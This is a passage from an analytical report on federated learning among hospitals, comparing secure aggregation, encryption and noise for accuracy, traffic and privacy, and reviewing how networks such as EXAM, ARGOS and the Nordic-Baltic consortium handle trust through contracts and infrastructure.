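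A network can also add up the updates in groups. With three groups of four hospitals, the server receives three sums and can compare them. If one looks wrong, the source is one of the four hospitals in that group. But each update is less private, because it is added to three others instead of eleven. The groups also have to stay the same, because the server could work out individual updates by comparing sums from different groupings.

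Zero-knowledge proofs offer a more precise check, because they let a hospital prove a statement about its update to the other hospitals without revealing anything else. To prove that a number lies between 0 and 8,191, for example, the hospital can write it as 13 binary digits, commit to each digit, and prove that each is 0 or 1. It also has to prove that these digits belong to the update it submitted, since it could otherwise prove something about a harmless update and send a different one.

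Proofs for every weight take a lot of computing. The digit-reading network would need about 2.6 million binary digits per update. Computing one power per digit, at 50 microseconds each, would take over 2 minutes per hospital in every round. The prostate model would take about 80 minutes. Methods that check a few random combinations of the weights need much less computing but allow a small chance of error. Wang and colleagues list zero-knowledge proofs only as a direction for future research on blockchain-based medical systems.

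Bounds limit the damage from poisoning but don't prevent it. In the example, the server sent out a weight of 0.50. If no hospital may change it by more than 0.10, hospital A can send at most 0.60, which moves the average from 0.55 to 0.57. A can push in the same direction every round, although the honest hospitals will keep pulling the weight back.

The bound is hard to choose when honest hospitals differ widely. A children's hospital might have good reason to change the weight by 0.30. A bound of 0.10 would suppress most of what the model could learn from its patients, while a bound of 0.30 would let A send 0.80 and move the average to 0.59. Death rates differed more than threefold among the 49 intensive-care hospitals that Tertulino and colleagues studied, so an honest update can easily look suspicious. A strict filter would tend to reject the hospitals with the most unusual patients, though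 their records are often the best reason to form a network.

Researchers disagree about what a large change means. According to the European Union briefing, some treat it as a sign of good data when the participants' data are similar, while others find that it may be a sign of bad data when the data differ.

Hospitals can also keep their updates secret unless something goes wrong. If the combined model suddenly gets worse, the network can ask a suspected hospital to show its update to an investigator the members chose in advance. The hospital cannot substitute a clean update because it committed to the original earlier. Only the investigator sees what the update reveals about that hospital's patients. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and every hospital has to store its old updates, which an intruder could steal.

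## What privacy costs in accuracy and communication

Protecting patients' privacy in a federated project can reduce accuracy and increase network traffic and computing time. *Balancing Privacy–Quality–Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (Wang, Chiasserini and Schiller, 2026) cites a proof that no method can achieve the best possible privacy, accuracy and efficiency at once. For a dozen hospitals, though, some protections sacrifice very little accuracy or efficiency.

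### How much data a project moves

Take a model with 25 million weights, about the size of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. At 4 bytes per weight, one copy takes up 100 megabytes. In each round, ten hospitals each download one copy and upload another, so 100 rounds move

100 MB × 10 hospitals × 2 directions × 100 rounds = 200 GB.

Each hospital transfers a tenth of this. *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested encrypted federated learning over several connections, including one of 15.6 megabytes per second between the western United States and northern Europe. At that speed, a hospital would spend about 21 minutes on transfers over the whole project. Training usually takes far longer. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), two hospitals trained a model to outline organs before children's radiotherapy, and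 communication took less than 3% of the training time.

Hospitals can reduce network traffic by training for longer between reports. Suppose each hospital needs 1,800 training steps in total. Reporting after every step would move 3.6 terabytes. Reporting every 18 steps would take 100 rounds and move 200 gigabytes, and reporting every 180 steps would take 10 rounds and move 20 gigabytes.

That calculation assumes the total number of steps stays the same. This is unlikely if the hospitals' data differ, because their models then drift apart and the network may need extra rounds. An increase as large as the one McMahan and colleagues saw with unevenly divided digits would turn 200 gigabytes into 2.3 terabytes.

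Heterogeneity also hurts accuracy directly. Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, divided the records of one Boston hospital, from the public database MIMIC-IV, among simulated hospitals. They then predicted which patients would return within 30 days. The average scores, where 1 is perfect, were as follows:

| Training | Very uneven split | More even split |
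| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 0.762 | 0.731 |
| Federated averaging | 0.806 | 0.842 |
| FedPer | 0.831 | 0.841 |

Pooled training scored 0.86. Federated averaging came close to that with the more even split, where it beat local training by 0.111, but its lead fell to 0.044 with the very uneven split. FedPer, in which each hospital keeps its own final layers and shares the rest, recovered most of the lost performance and raised the worst-off hospital's score from 0.757 to 0.822.

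### What compression saves

If each weight takes one byte instead of four, the project moves 50 gigabytes instead of 200. A hospital can also send only the 1% of weights that changed most. At 4 bytes for each value and 4 for its position, each upload is then 2 megabytes instead of 100. The download shrinks less because the ten hospitals may choose different weights. Together these could make up to 10% of the model, which would take 20 megabytes. The project would then move about 22 gigabytes in total.

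Jin and colleagues report similar savings in practice. One compression method, which adds whatever it leaves out of one update to the next, cut traffic by 60% for a network with 12.6 million weights. Training only a small add-on to the language model BERT cut its traffic by 96%, from 418 megabytes to 17.

Secure aggregation makes updates harder to compress. A masked update looks like random numbers, which no program can compress, so a hospital has to compress its update before masking it. The hospitals also have to send updates for the same weights, rather than each choosing its own 1%, because the masks for a weight cancel only if every hospital includes it.

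### What encryption adds

Jin and colleagues found that homomorphic encryption enlarged a ResNet-50 update from 97.8 megabytes to 1.58 gigabytes, a factor of 16.58. In the ten-hospital example, each copy would grow to about 1.7 gigabytes and the project would transfer 3.3 terabytes. Over the transatlantic connection, each hospital's transfers would take almost 6 hours instead of 21 minutes. That delay is tolerable if training takes days, but not if it takes an hour.

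The computing overhead is smaller. With three participants, combining the ResNet-50 updates took 47 seconds under encryption and 5 seconds without it, so 100 rounds would take just over an hour longer.

Hospitals can save traffic by encrypting only some of the weights. When Jin and colleagues encrypted the 10% that reveal most about the training data, a reconstruction attack from 2019 failed. When they chose the weights at random, they had to encrypt 42.5% to stop it. On another image network, encrypting 10% of the weights multiplied the traffic by 2.56, which would mean about 510 gigabytes in the example. As a rule of thumb, they suggest encrypting the most sensitive 30% plus the first and last layers. A newer attack may still succeed using the unencrypted weights, so partial encryption is much weaker protection than encrypting everything.

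*A Privacy-Centric Approach* (2025) reduces the upload instead. Each hospital encrypts its update with an ordinary cipher, and the server converts it into homomorphic form. This cut the upload from 17 megabytes to about 1, but the download was still 16.8 megabytes. The method also uses an encrypted key of 738.5 megabytes. If a hospital sends that key once, the smaller uploads offset it after about 47 rounds.

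Some reported reductions in upload size depend on an unusual baseline. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) reports that encrypting a short summary of each medical image instead of a gradient cut one round's upload from 32.1 to 1.07 gigabytes. But the larger figure counts a separate encrypted gradient for every image. In ordinary federated learning, each hospital combines its gradients before sending them, so three hospitals would upload about 29 megabytes in total, far less than the summaries.

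Secure aggregation adds about a quarter to the uploads, so total traffic in the example grows only from 200 gigabytes to about 225. Checking the server's sum can increase traffic more. Rajabi and Toorani had an independent notary keep short check values for ten sites' updates, which raised the protocol's traffic over 100 rounds from 248 megabytes to 491. Most of the increase comes from sending the total back to every site. A network could avoid much of this increase by letting hospitals calculate the new model from that total instead of downloading the model as well.

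### Beating local training and matching pooled training

A hospital gains by joining a federated network if the shared model is more accurate than one trained only on that hospital's records. If the shared model also matches one trained on all the hospitals' pooled records, the network can keep records at each hospital without losing accuracy. A study can show one of these results without showing the other.

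*Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular* (2026) used dental X-rays from eight participants to judge where wisdom teeth lie relative to a canal in the jaw. The AUC averaged 0.672 for local training, compared with 0.757 for federated training and 0.831 for pooled training. The federated model significantly outperformed seven of the eight local models but closed only about half of the gap between local and pooled training.

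*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) used records from three institutions. Federated training came close to pooled training but did not consistently beat local training on all of an institution's data. Matching pooled training is a weaker result when pooling improves little on local training.

Most comparisons find a small gap in accuracy between federated and pooled training. *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality* (Tahir, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies and found an average AUC of 0.81 for federated training and 0.82 for pooled training. The margins of error were about 0.05 either way, and four of the nine studies had a high risk of bias. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* also found comparable performance at two Florida hospitals. In the benchmark *Med-MMFL* (2026), the gap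 was typically less than 1 to 1.5%, but on one collection of chest X-rays pooled training was nearly 7% more accurate than the best federated method.

Comparisons with local training are less encouraging, especially when the data come from separate institutions. Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues, in *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, used Danish and Norwegian registries to predict death within a year of surgery for colorectal cancer. The AUCs were as follows:

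| Model | Danish patients | Norwegian patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danish data only | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Norwegian data only | 0.784 | 0.802 |
| Federated | 0.805 | 0.791 |

The federated model did no better than each country's own model on that country's patients. On Norwegian patients it did slightly worse, though the difference is within the margin of error. Its performance was almost exactly the same as the Danish model's. Wiqvist and colleagues conclude that federated learning improves generalizability, meaning performance on patients other than those a model was trained on. The evidence for this is thin, because the Danish model did just as well in both countries. They also had no model trained on the pooled records, so they could not show whether combining the records could have helped at all.

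Two smaller comparisons also found little benefit from joining a federation. In *FedMann*, a two-site study of the blood cancer multiple myeloma, the federated model had an AUC of 0.69 and the local one 0.70. In *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury*, federated models for kidney injury mostly scored higher than local models at four centres, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

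Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026) compared federated training with both baselines, pooled and local training, in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*. They ran the test on one machine, using data from five separate intensive-care databases in four countries. The headline AUCs were 0.81 for pooled training and 0.74 for federated training, but these figures exaggerate the difference because the first was calculated on all the test patients together and the second is a plain average of the five databases. At individual sites, the gap was between 0.01 and 0.05. Local models did best on their own institutions' patients, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.84.

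Hospitals with little data or weak models have the most to gain from federated learning. Of the 25 blood donation centres that Zhang and colleagues studied, 24 improved on local training, and those with the worst local models improved most. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* reports the same pattern. A large hospital may therefore be helping mainly other hospitals' patients, which is reasonable but harder to justify to its board.

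*Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* found that pooling data improved predictions more when there was less training data. It split one Danish registry of osteoarthritis patients into five regions and predicted changes in the patients' pain. With all the training data, local models explained 32% of the variation on average and the pooled model explained 34%. With a quarter of the data, they explained 21% and 31%.

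The federated model explained 35% in both cases, apparently better than pooled training. But it was a linear regression built by adding up each region's totals, which gives the same answer as pooling the records, so any advantage must come from some other difference between the runs. For the paper's second dataset, a European survey, the abstract gives a federated AUC of 0.71 but the results table gives 0.79. The paper's comparison of local with pooled training is more trustworthy than its claim that federated training does better than both.

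### Noise and encryption on the same data

In April 2026, Sharma and colleagues compared federated training with and without each of two protections, noise and homomorphic encryption. Their heart-disease models used ten facts about each person, such as age, diabetes and medication. The table gives the AUC and, in brackets, the share of future cases the model identified.

| Training | Neural network | Logistic regression |
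| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | 0.672 (16.6%) | 0.670 (20.5%) |
| Federated | 0.680 (18.4%) | 0.663 (20.4%) |
| Federated, encrypted | 0.686 (19.0%) | 0.664 (20.5%) |
| Federated, with noise | 0.657 (7.9%) | 0.623 (1.8%) |

Neither federated training nor encryption had a clear effect on accuracy. Adding noise lowered the AUC by 0.023 for the neural network and 0.040 for logistic regression, and the share of cases caught fell much more. At its cut-off, the neural network with noise flagged 7.9% of the people who went on to have heart trouble and 10.4% of those who didn't, which is worse than flagging people at random.

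Patients got little protection in return. The neural network's noise setting was ε = 1 per round, so simple addition over 250 rounds gives a total ε of 250. The setting for logistic regression was ε = 10,000, which guarantees practically no privacy.

The full runs took almost equally long with noise and with encryption, although Sharma and colleagues also describe noise as requiring less computation. The encrypted neural network stopped improving within 20 rounds, while the one trained with noise needed about 50. If the hospitals had stopped each run when its network stopped improving, the encrypted run would have taken about 85 minutes and the noisy one about three and a half hours. Noise can therefore increase traffic and computing too, even though it doesn't make each update larger.

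Pooled training of the neural network took 7 seconds, against 10.5 hours for plain federated training. Local training, rather than communication, took nearly 10 of those hours, because each site made 20 passes through its data in each of 250 rounds. The smaller sites also spent most of each round waiting for Stockholm, which had nearly two-thirds of the people.

The study ran over the public internet between separate organisations, but the data came from national registries that the researchers divided among four sites to resemble Swedish counties. Real hospitals would probably differ more from one another. The study had no local baseline, so it can't show whether any site gained by joining. The researchers also tested the pooled and federated models on different sets of patients, so small differences in the results mean little.

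Brännvall and colleagues ran similar tests in 2023 in response to the Swedish regulator's report on the heart-failure pilot. They used two public datasets: 1,000 people from a heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, and 10,015 images of skin lesions. To measure the effect of noise, they trained a logistic regression on the heart data and the last layer of ResNet-18 on the images, with these accuracies:

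| ε | Heart disease | Skin lesions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| 30 | 68.2% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 67.9% | 35.6% |
| 0.1 | 67.3% | 19.2% |

Logistic regression lost almost no accuracy, while the image model became useless. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, however, logistic regression lost more accuracy than the neural network. Brännvall and colleagues clipped gradients and added noise at each training step, whereas the Swedish sites added noise to finished updates. A hospital can't assume that a result for one model and one method will hold for another.

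Brännvall and colleagues tested encryption by splitting the same datasets evenly among up to 16 simulated hospitals. With 16 hospitals and the CKKS scheme, accuracy on heart disease was 69.2%, compared with 69.3% without encryption, and accuracy on skin lesions was 67.2% with or without it. A different scheme cut accuracy on heart disease to 58.3% when one of its settings was too small, but a larger setting removed the loss. Jin and colleagues also found that CKKS did not change accuracy once they stored numbers precisely enough.

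The skin result is weaker evidence than it looks. About two-thirds of the images show ordinary moles, so a program that labeled every image a mole would score about 67%. The trained model learned little beyond that baseline, so its result can't show much about whether encryption harms learning.

The file sizes also understate how much encryption expands the skin model. The encrypted model took up 334 kilobytes and the unencrypted one 92, less than a fourfold difference, but the unencrypted file used about 25 bytes per number. At the usual 4 bytes, it would take up 14 kilobytes and the expansion would be about 23 times, closer to what Jin and colleagues measured.

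### Combining protections

Noise reduces accuracy and encryption increases network traffic, so Wang and colleagues alternated them, adding noise in some rounds and encrypting the most sensitive weights in others. In tests on everyday photographs and pictures of clothing, alternating gave the best balance when they required strong protection against reconstruction attacks. Noise-based methods did better at intermediate levels of protection.

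This approach is a poor fit for hospitals that also worry about the finished model revealing patient data. The encrypted rounds train on patient records without adding noise, so the model has no differential privacy guarantee. Wang and colleagues also left out secure aggregation because it requires participants to coordinate, but a dozen hospitals can manage that.

*Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends using encrypted connections and secure aggregation by default, and adding noise when a project needs a formal privacy guarantee. The measurements support this approach, because secure aggregation reduces accuracy much less than noise does.

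The table below compares the protections, using the ten-hospital example for traffic. The costs of protected hardware are expectations rather than measurements.

| Protection | What it hides, and from whom | Accuracy | Traffic | Computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federated learning alone | The records themselves, from everyone outside the hospital, but not what updates reveal | Often within 0.02 AUC of pooled training, sometimes 0.07 below | 200 GB | Training at every hospital |
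| Secure aggregation | Each hospital's update, from the server, unless too many hospitals help it | Usually less than 1 percentage point lost | About 225 GB | Seconds per round |
| Homomorphic encryption | Updates and the shared model, from anyone without the key | No measurable loss at suitable settings | About 3.3 TB | About 40 seconds more per round |
| Trusted execution environment | Updates, from the server's operator, if the chip is secure | No loss expected | About 200 GB | Close to normal |
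| Noise added by each hospital | Any one patient's influence, from the server, other hospitals and users of the model | From almost none to most of the model's value, depending on ε, the model and the number of patients | 200 GB, or more if training needs extra rounds | A separate gradient for every patient |
| Noise shared among hospitals, with masks | Any one patient's influence, from anyone who sees the sum or the model | Smaller loss than when each hospital adds the full noise | About 225 GB, possibly over many more rounds | A separate gradient for every patient, plus masking |

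## How working hospital networks have handled trust

Hospitals that train models together have relied mainly on contracts, ethics approvals and encrypted connections. Few networks have reported masking updates, using homomorphic encryption or adding enough noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so whoever runs the server can usually read each hospital's update.

### Two early consortia

In 2020, twenty institutes around the world trained EXAM, a model that predicts how much oxygen a patient with COVID-19 symptoms will need. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and the chip maker Nvidia led the project. The model used vital signs, blood tests and chest X-rays from about 16,000 cases. In *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) reported an average AUC above 0.92, 16% higher than for models trained at single sites.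 The local average was therefore about 0.79. The federated model's advantage rose to 38% when they tested the local models on other sites' patients.

Review boards at the institutes approved the work. The extra technical protection was meant to guard against thieves who might intercept updates on the way to the server, not against the server's operator. In the later *Nature Medicine* version, Dayan and colleagues tested sending only a quarter of the changes to the weights and found that the model did about as well. This reduces what a thief or an operator receives, but it guarantees little, because part of an update can still reveal patient data. In the earlier example, two of the three numbers in the update are enough to work out the 71-year-old's age.

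The second consortium was much larger, with 71 sites on six continents. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used MRI scans of 6,314 patients from these sites to train a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The University of Pennsylvania led the initiative, according to the software paper *OpenFL*. Compared with a public model trained on 231 patients, the final model was 33% better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour. The comparison shows how much the additional data helped, but not whether a hospital with a large collection of its own would gain by joining.

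In later work by the same initiative, models generalised well on average but failed on some sites' data, according to the Luxembourg Institute of Health's *Federated Learning*. A hospital should therefore test a shared model on its own patients before using it, even if the model works well at 70 other sites.

Pati and colleagues described their sites as a trusted network whose members confirmed each other's identity through personal contact, and they considered encrypted connections and trusted execution environments sufficient. They discussed homomorphic encryption and differential privacy as further options, but noted that these can require more computing or make the model less accurate. They also had no automatic way to check the quality of each site's contributions.

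### A lung-cancer network with a separate averaging server

ARGOS is a network of 12 hospitals in eight countries that trains models to outline lung tumours on CT scans, a step in planning radiotherapy. *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train*, by Choudhury, Volmer and colleagues, describes in unusual detail how the network works.

The hospitals had scans from 2,078 patients and used 1,606 for training and 472 for testing. They trained in two overlapping groups of seven and six hospitals, so neither model learned from all 12. In each round, every hospital ran 10,000 training steps, which took about 40 minutes. One group completed 64 rounds and the other 26, and neither model improved significantly after round 26.

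Choudhury and colleagues wanted to test the infrastructure rather than produce the best model. They didn't compare their models with local or pooled training, and they say the models need more work before they are accurate enough for clinical use. The study shows that 12 hospitals can run such a network, but it doesn't show whether any of them gained a better model from it.

The ARGOS network runs on Vantage6, an open-source program whose central server normally stores the intermediate results of training. The ARGOS team moved the averaging of model weights to a second machine, the "secure aggregation server". Each hospital sends its weights there with a digital token that changes every round, and the second machine sends back the averaged model. The central server passes on instructions and stores only the final model.

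The second machine's name is misleading because the machine doesn't use the cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation. It receives every hospital's weights unmasked and keeps them in a temporary folder while it averages them. The central server receives only the combined result, as Choudhury and colleagues write, but only because the second machine has access to the individual updates.

The extra server prevents researchers who use the network from downloading the intermediate models, and an intruder who breaks into the central server would find only the finished model. But one company, Medical Data Works, hosts both servers, on separate machines in Microsoft's cloud. The paper discloses that two of its seven authors co-founded the company, own shares in it and serve as directors. With this design, the hospitals need to trust the researchers less, but they still have to trust the company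 and, to a lesser extent, Microsoft.

Choudhury and colleagues also argue that sending weights instead of gradients prevents the leakage that gradients cause, though they accept that weights can leak too. This switch alone adds little protection, because the server also has the starting weights and can calculate how they changed. The 10,000 training steps per round probably protect patients far more.

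The team checked the software against ten common types of web security flaw and judged it well protected. This is useful evidence of protection against outside attackers, but it can't show what the operator does with the weights hospitals send it. Similarly, the tokens prove which hospital sent an update but not that the server averaged it correctly.

With two servers already in place, the network could reduce this trust quite easily. If numbers wrap back to 0 after 99, a hospital that holds 5 could send a random number, such as 62, to one server and 43 to the other, because 62 + 43 is 105, which wraps to 5. Each server would add up what it received, and combining the two totals in the same way would give the sum of all the hospitals' numbers. Neither server alone could work out a hospital's number. This works only if two organisations that won't collude run the servers, so it wouldn't protect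 the hospitals' numbers while one company hosts both.

For now, the hospitals rely on approvals and agreements: each hospital's ethics board approved the project, each member signed an agreement to use the infrastructure, and the partners agree on an analysis before it runs. The consortium has also published a template of its agreement for other networks to adapt. These approvals and agreements control who joins and what the network is for, but an ethics board doesn't watch the server after approving a project. Choudhury and colleagues leave homomorphic encryption to future work.

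### Two platforms still in testing

DataTools4Heart, an EU-funded heart disease project, does not yet have a finished model but already uses real records. According to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*, seven hospitals are testing its platform in the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, the Czech Republic and Romania. The software converts each hospital's records to a common format, extracts information from clinical notes in several languages, and trains models across the sites.

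Much of the work so far has concerned data quality. The team changed its import tools to catch inconsistencies and coding errors earlier, and it is comparing ways to handle missing values. The project's coordinator, Karim Lekadir, said that running on real hospital data "turns an architecture into a usable platform". The European Society of Cardiology helps set the clinical requirements and judges whether the tools fit everyday practice, but as a medical society it is not well placed to check a server.

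The platform also includes a tool that generates synthetic patient data with differential privacy. The noise this tool adds does not protect the updates a hospital sends when training a separate model on real records. Before joining, a hospital would still need to ask who runs the server, whether that organisation can read individual updates, and what privacy budget applies to the federated models.

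Canada's Digital Health and Discovery Platform, led by the Terry Fox Research Institute, puts more emphasis on who may use the data. DHDP's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* gives the example of a researcher in Vancouver who wants to study breast cancer patients in Montreal and Toronto:

1. A central hub shows the researcher which hospitals have relevant data. It holds only table names, record counts and date ranges.
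2. The researcher applies to each hospital, which decides under its own rules.
3. If a hospital agrees, the analysis or model goes to a computer inside that hospital, called an edge node.

Edge nodes connect only to data sources the hospital has approved. Automated tools look for names, health numbers and dates of birth, and the hub checks users' identities and permissions.

Requiring each hospital's approval is a safeguard because the hub can't grant access on a hospital's behalf. But the hospitals rely on the hub to identify people correctly, so someone who took control of it might be able to impersonate an approved researcher. A count alone can also be revealing if a hospital has only one patient with a rare disease. DHDP acknowledges that both summary information and AI models can expose sensitive details, and that a federated design can't guarantee privacy. That is more candid than much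 of the promotion of federated learning, but a hospital that approves a project still doesn't know what its updates will reveal.

### Rules and running costs in the Nordic-Baltic network

The Nordic-Baltic network shows why even a well-organised group may take years to train on patients' records. The first report from Chomutare and colleagues, based mainly at Norwegian and Swedish institutions, covers six connected sites, only two of them hospitals. They began with a public set of medical texts so that a technical mistake couldn't expose anyone. The model was trained to find mentions of diseases, and its F1 score was 0.97 with two sites and 0.96 with six.

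These results show that the connections work, but not how well the network would handle patient records in five languages, because Chomutare and colleagues had not yet dealt with differences between the sites' data.

They found the law uncertain because no common European rules yet governed health data networks that span several countries. Each member had to follow the GDPR and its own country's laws, and get its own permits. They describe ethical and legal review as a cycle, since the same questions come back as a project changes. The European Health Data Space should eventually settle some of these questions.

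The network was also short of money, so it chose existing software, Nvidia's FLARE, instead of building its own. Each site needed a graphics processor and people skilled in data science, security, law and medicine. Staff spent a lot of time on problems such as firewalls. Chomutare and colleagues say that their funding was "not nearly enough", and they worry that smaller institutions couldn't keep up.

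The members' code of conduct requires them to keep data confidential, use encryption and access controls, and be open about a model's biases and limits. A separate agreement sets out how to settle disputes. These promises are sensible, but a member could break one without anyone noticing. The network also lists multifactor authentication and differential privacy among its defences, but without a stated privacy budget, nobody can tell how much protection differential privacy gives.

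### A simulation described as a success in several hospitals

Announcements can make a project sound closer to hospital use than it is. In October 2026, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology announced that its researchers had developed federated learning for radiotherapy. According to the subheading of the press release, idw's *Föderiertes Lernen* (2026), they demonstrated technical feasibility in several hospitals.

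Raggio, Zaffino and Spadea (2026), in *A privacy-preserving federated learning framework for generalizable CBCT to synthetic CT translation*, trained a model to turn the rough scans that position a patient for radiotherapy into images resembling a proper CT scan. This could spare some patients an extra scan. The experiment ran on one computer, using public data that four European centres had released for a competition. The researchers trained the model on 167 patients from three centres and tested it on 60 from the fourth.

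The model worked about as well at the new centre as at the three centres that took part in training. Its average error there was 75 Hounsfield units, on a scale where water is 0 and air is −1,000, compared with between 64 and 86 at the other three. This is good evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar scanners, but not that hospitals would trust the system, because none of them had to install or sign anything or send an update to anyone. The researchers say they used a single machine for prototyping, and they included the encrypted connections a real network would need.

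The same group tested attacks on its own software. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) tried gradient inversion, membership inference and poisoning on a related model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT images. They also examined secure aggregation and median averaging as defences. Gradient inversion recovered only coarse anatomy, with a PSNR of at most 11 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of at least 28% of the full brightness range.

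A hospital should read this as a result about one attack. The method dates from 2019, and attackers now have better ones.

### How much research reaches hospitals

Most published work on federated learning in health care resembles the Karlsruhe experiment more than ARGOS. The review that found real deployment in only about 5% of studies, by Teo and colleagues, dates from 2024. Newer reviews give higher figures, but they count different things:

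| Review | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teo and colleagues, health care | Real-life applications | About 5% |
| Shi and colleagues, cancer imaging | Studies that really trained across separate sites | 6 of 68 (9%) |
| *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, health care | Real-world clinical deployment | 13% |
| *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, heart disease | Studies that used real data from several sites | 9 of 22 (41%) |

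The increase from 5% to 9% or 13% may not mean that deployment is growing. The reviews cover different fields, and with only 68 studies, the difference between 5% and 9% could easily be due to chance.

The 41% shows how much the definition matters. A study can use real data from several sites without connecting them. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used Danish and Norwegian registries to model death after colorectal cancer surgery. They report that they trained the model on a local network segment and that no clinic uses it.

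Connecting hospitals doesn't mean that doctors use the resulting model, either. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer for cardiac CT* (2025) describes a real federation that trained on 8,104 heart scans at eight hospitals, but it is still a research project. A count of models that doctors use to treat patients would probably be lower than any figure in the table. However, reviews would miss any networks that companies and hospitals run without publishing.

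The reviews also show that researchers often protect privacy only by keeping records local. In Shi and colleagues' review, 53% of the cancer-imaging studies had no other privacy protection. Only 11 of the 22 heart disease studies clearly described a privacy or security mechanism. This does little harm in a simulation on public data, but hospitals that copy such a design will leave real patients' records with the same gaps in protection.

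### Are contracts enough?

One reading of this record is that contracts and audits are enough when institutions know each other. Hospitals already trust software suppliers and cloud companies with complete, named records, so demanding cryptography for a set of model weights may seem odd. A hospital can sue a known operator, report it to a regulator or leave the network. Contracts also cover matters that cryptography can't, such as who may sell the model and who pays after a breach.

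Contracts work less well against misuse that nobody can see, and they don't bind a thief. Audits could help with the first problem by checking who opened the updates. But even the detailed account of ARGOS describes only a security test of the software, not an outside audit of how the company handles updates. The experience of these networks therefore mostly supports using contracts, rather than contracts and audits together.

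The less flattering reading is that networks use contracts in place of protections that proved too burdensome. Some evidence supports this. Pati and colleagues pointed to the burden of stronger protections, the Nordic-Baltic network was short of money, and Ellrott and colleagues list operational complexity among the main drawbacks of federated learning in general.

This reading is convincing for noise. A small privacy budget can make a model useless, as it did for the 13 cities in the HIV study, and few hospitals would join a network to get a model worse than their own.

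Masking takes little time compared with training. Masking a prostate model with 7.4 million weights took less than 10 seconds per round, while an ARGOS hospital trained for 40 minutes per round. Even if masking took four times as long for the ARGOS model, it would add less than 2% to the training time. None of these networks reports abandoning masking after trying it because of the overhead.

Software and staffing are more likely obstacles to additional safeguards. Networks with little money use what their software already offers, and Chomutare and colleagues found no explicit support in FLARE for a form of secure aggregation that tolerates late participants. Each safeguard also needs someone at every site who can install and fix it, and ARGOS had more clinicians than IT specialists at its hospitals. Ethics boards and lawyers routinely ask for agreements, but nobody may be responsible for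 asking about the masks used in secure aggregation.

A hospital can ask for masking when it negotiates the contract. The operator may have a good reason to see individual updates, such as finding a hospital that reports creatinine in the wrong units. In that case, the contract should state who may look at an update, under what circumstances, and how the hospital will find out.
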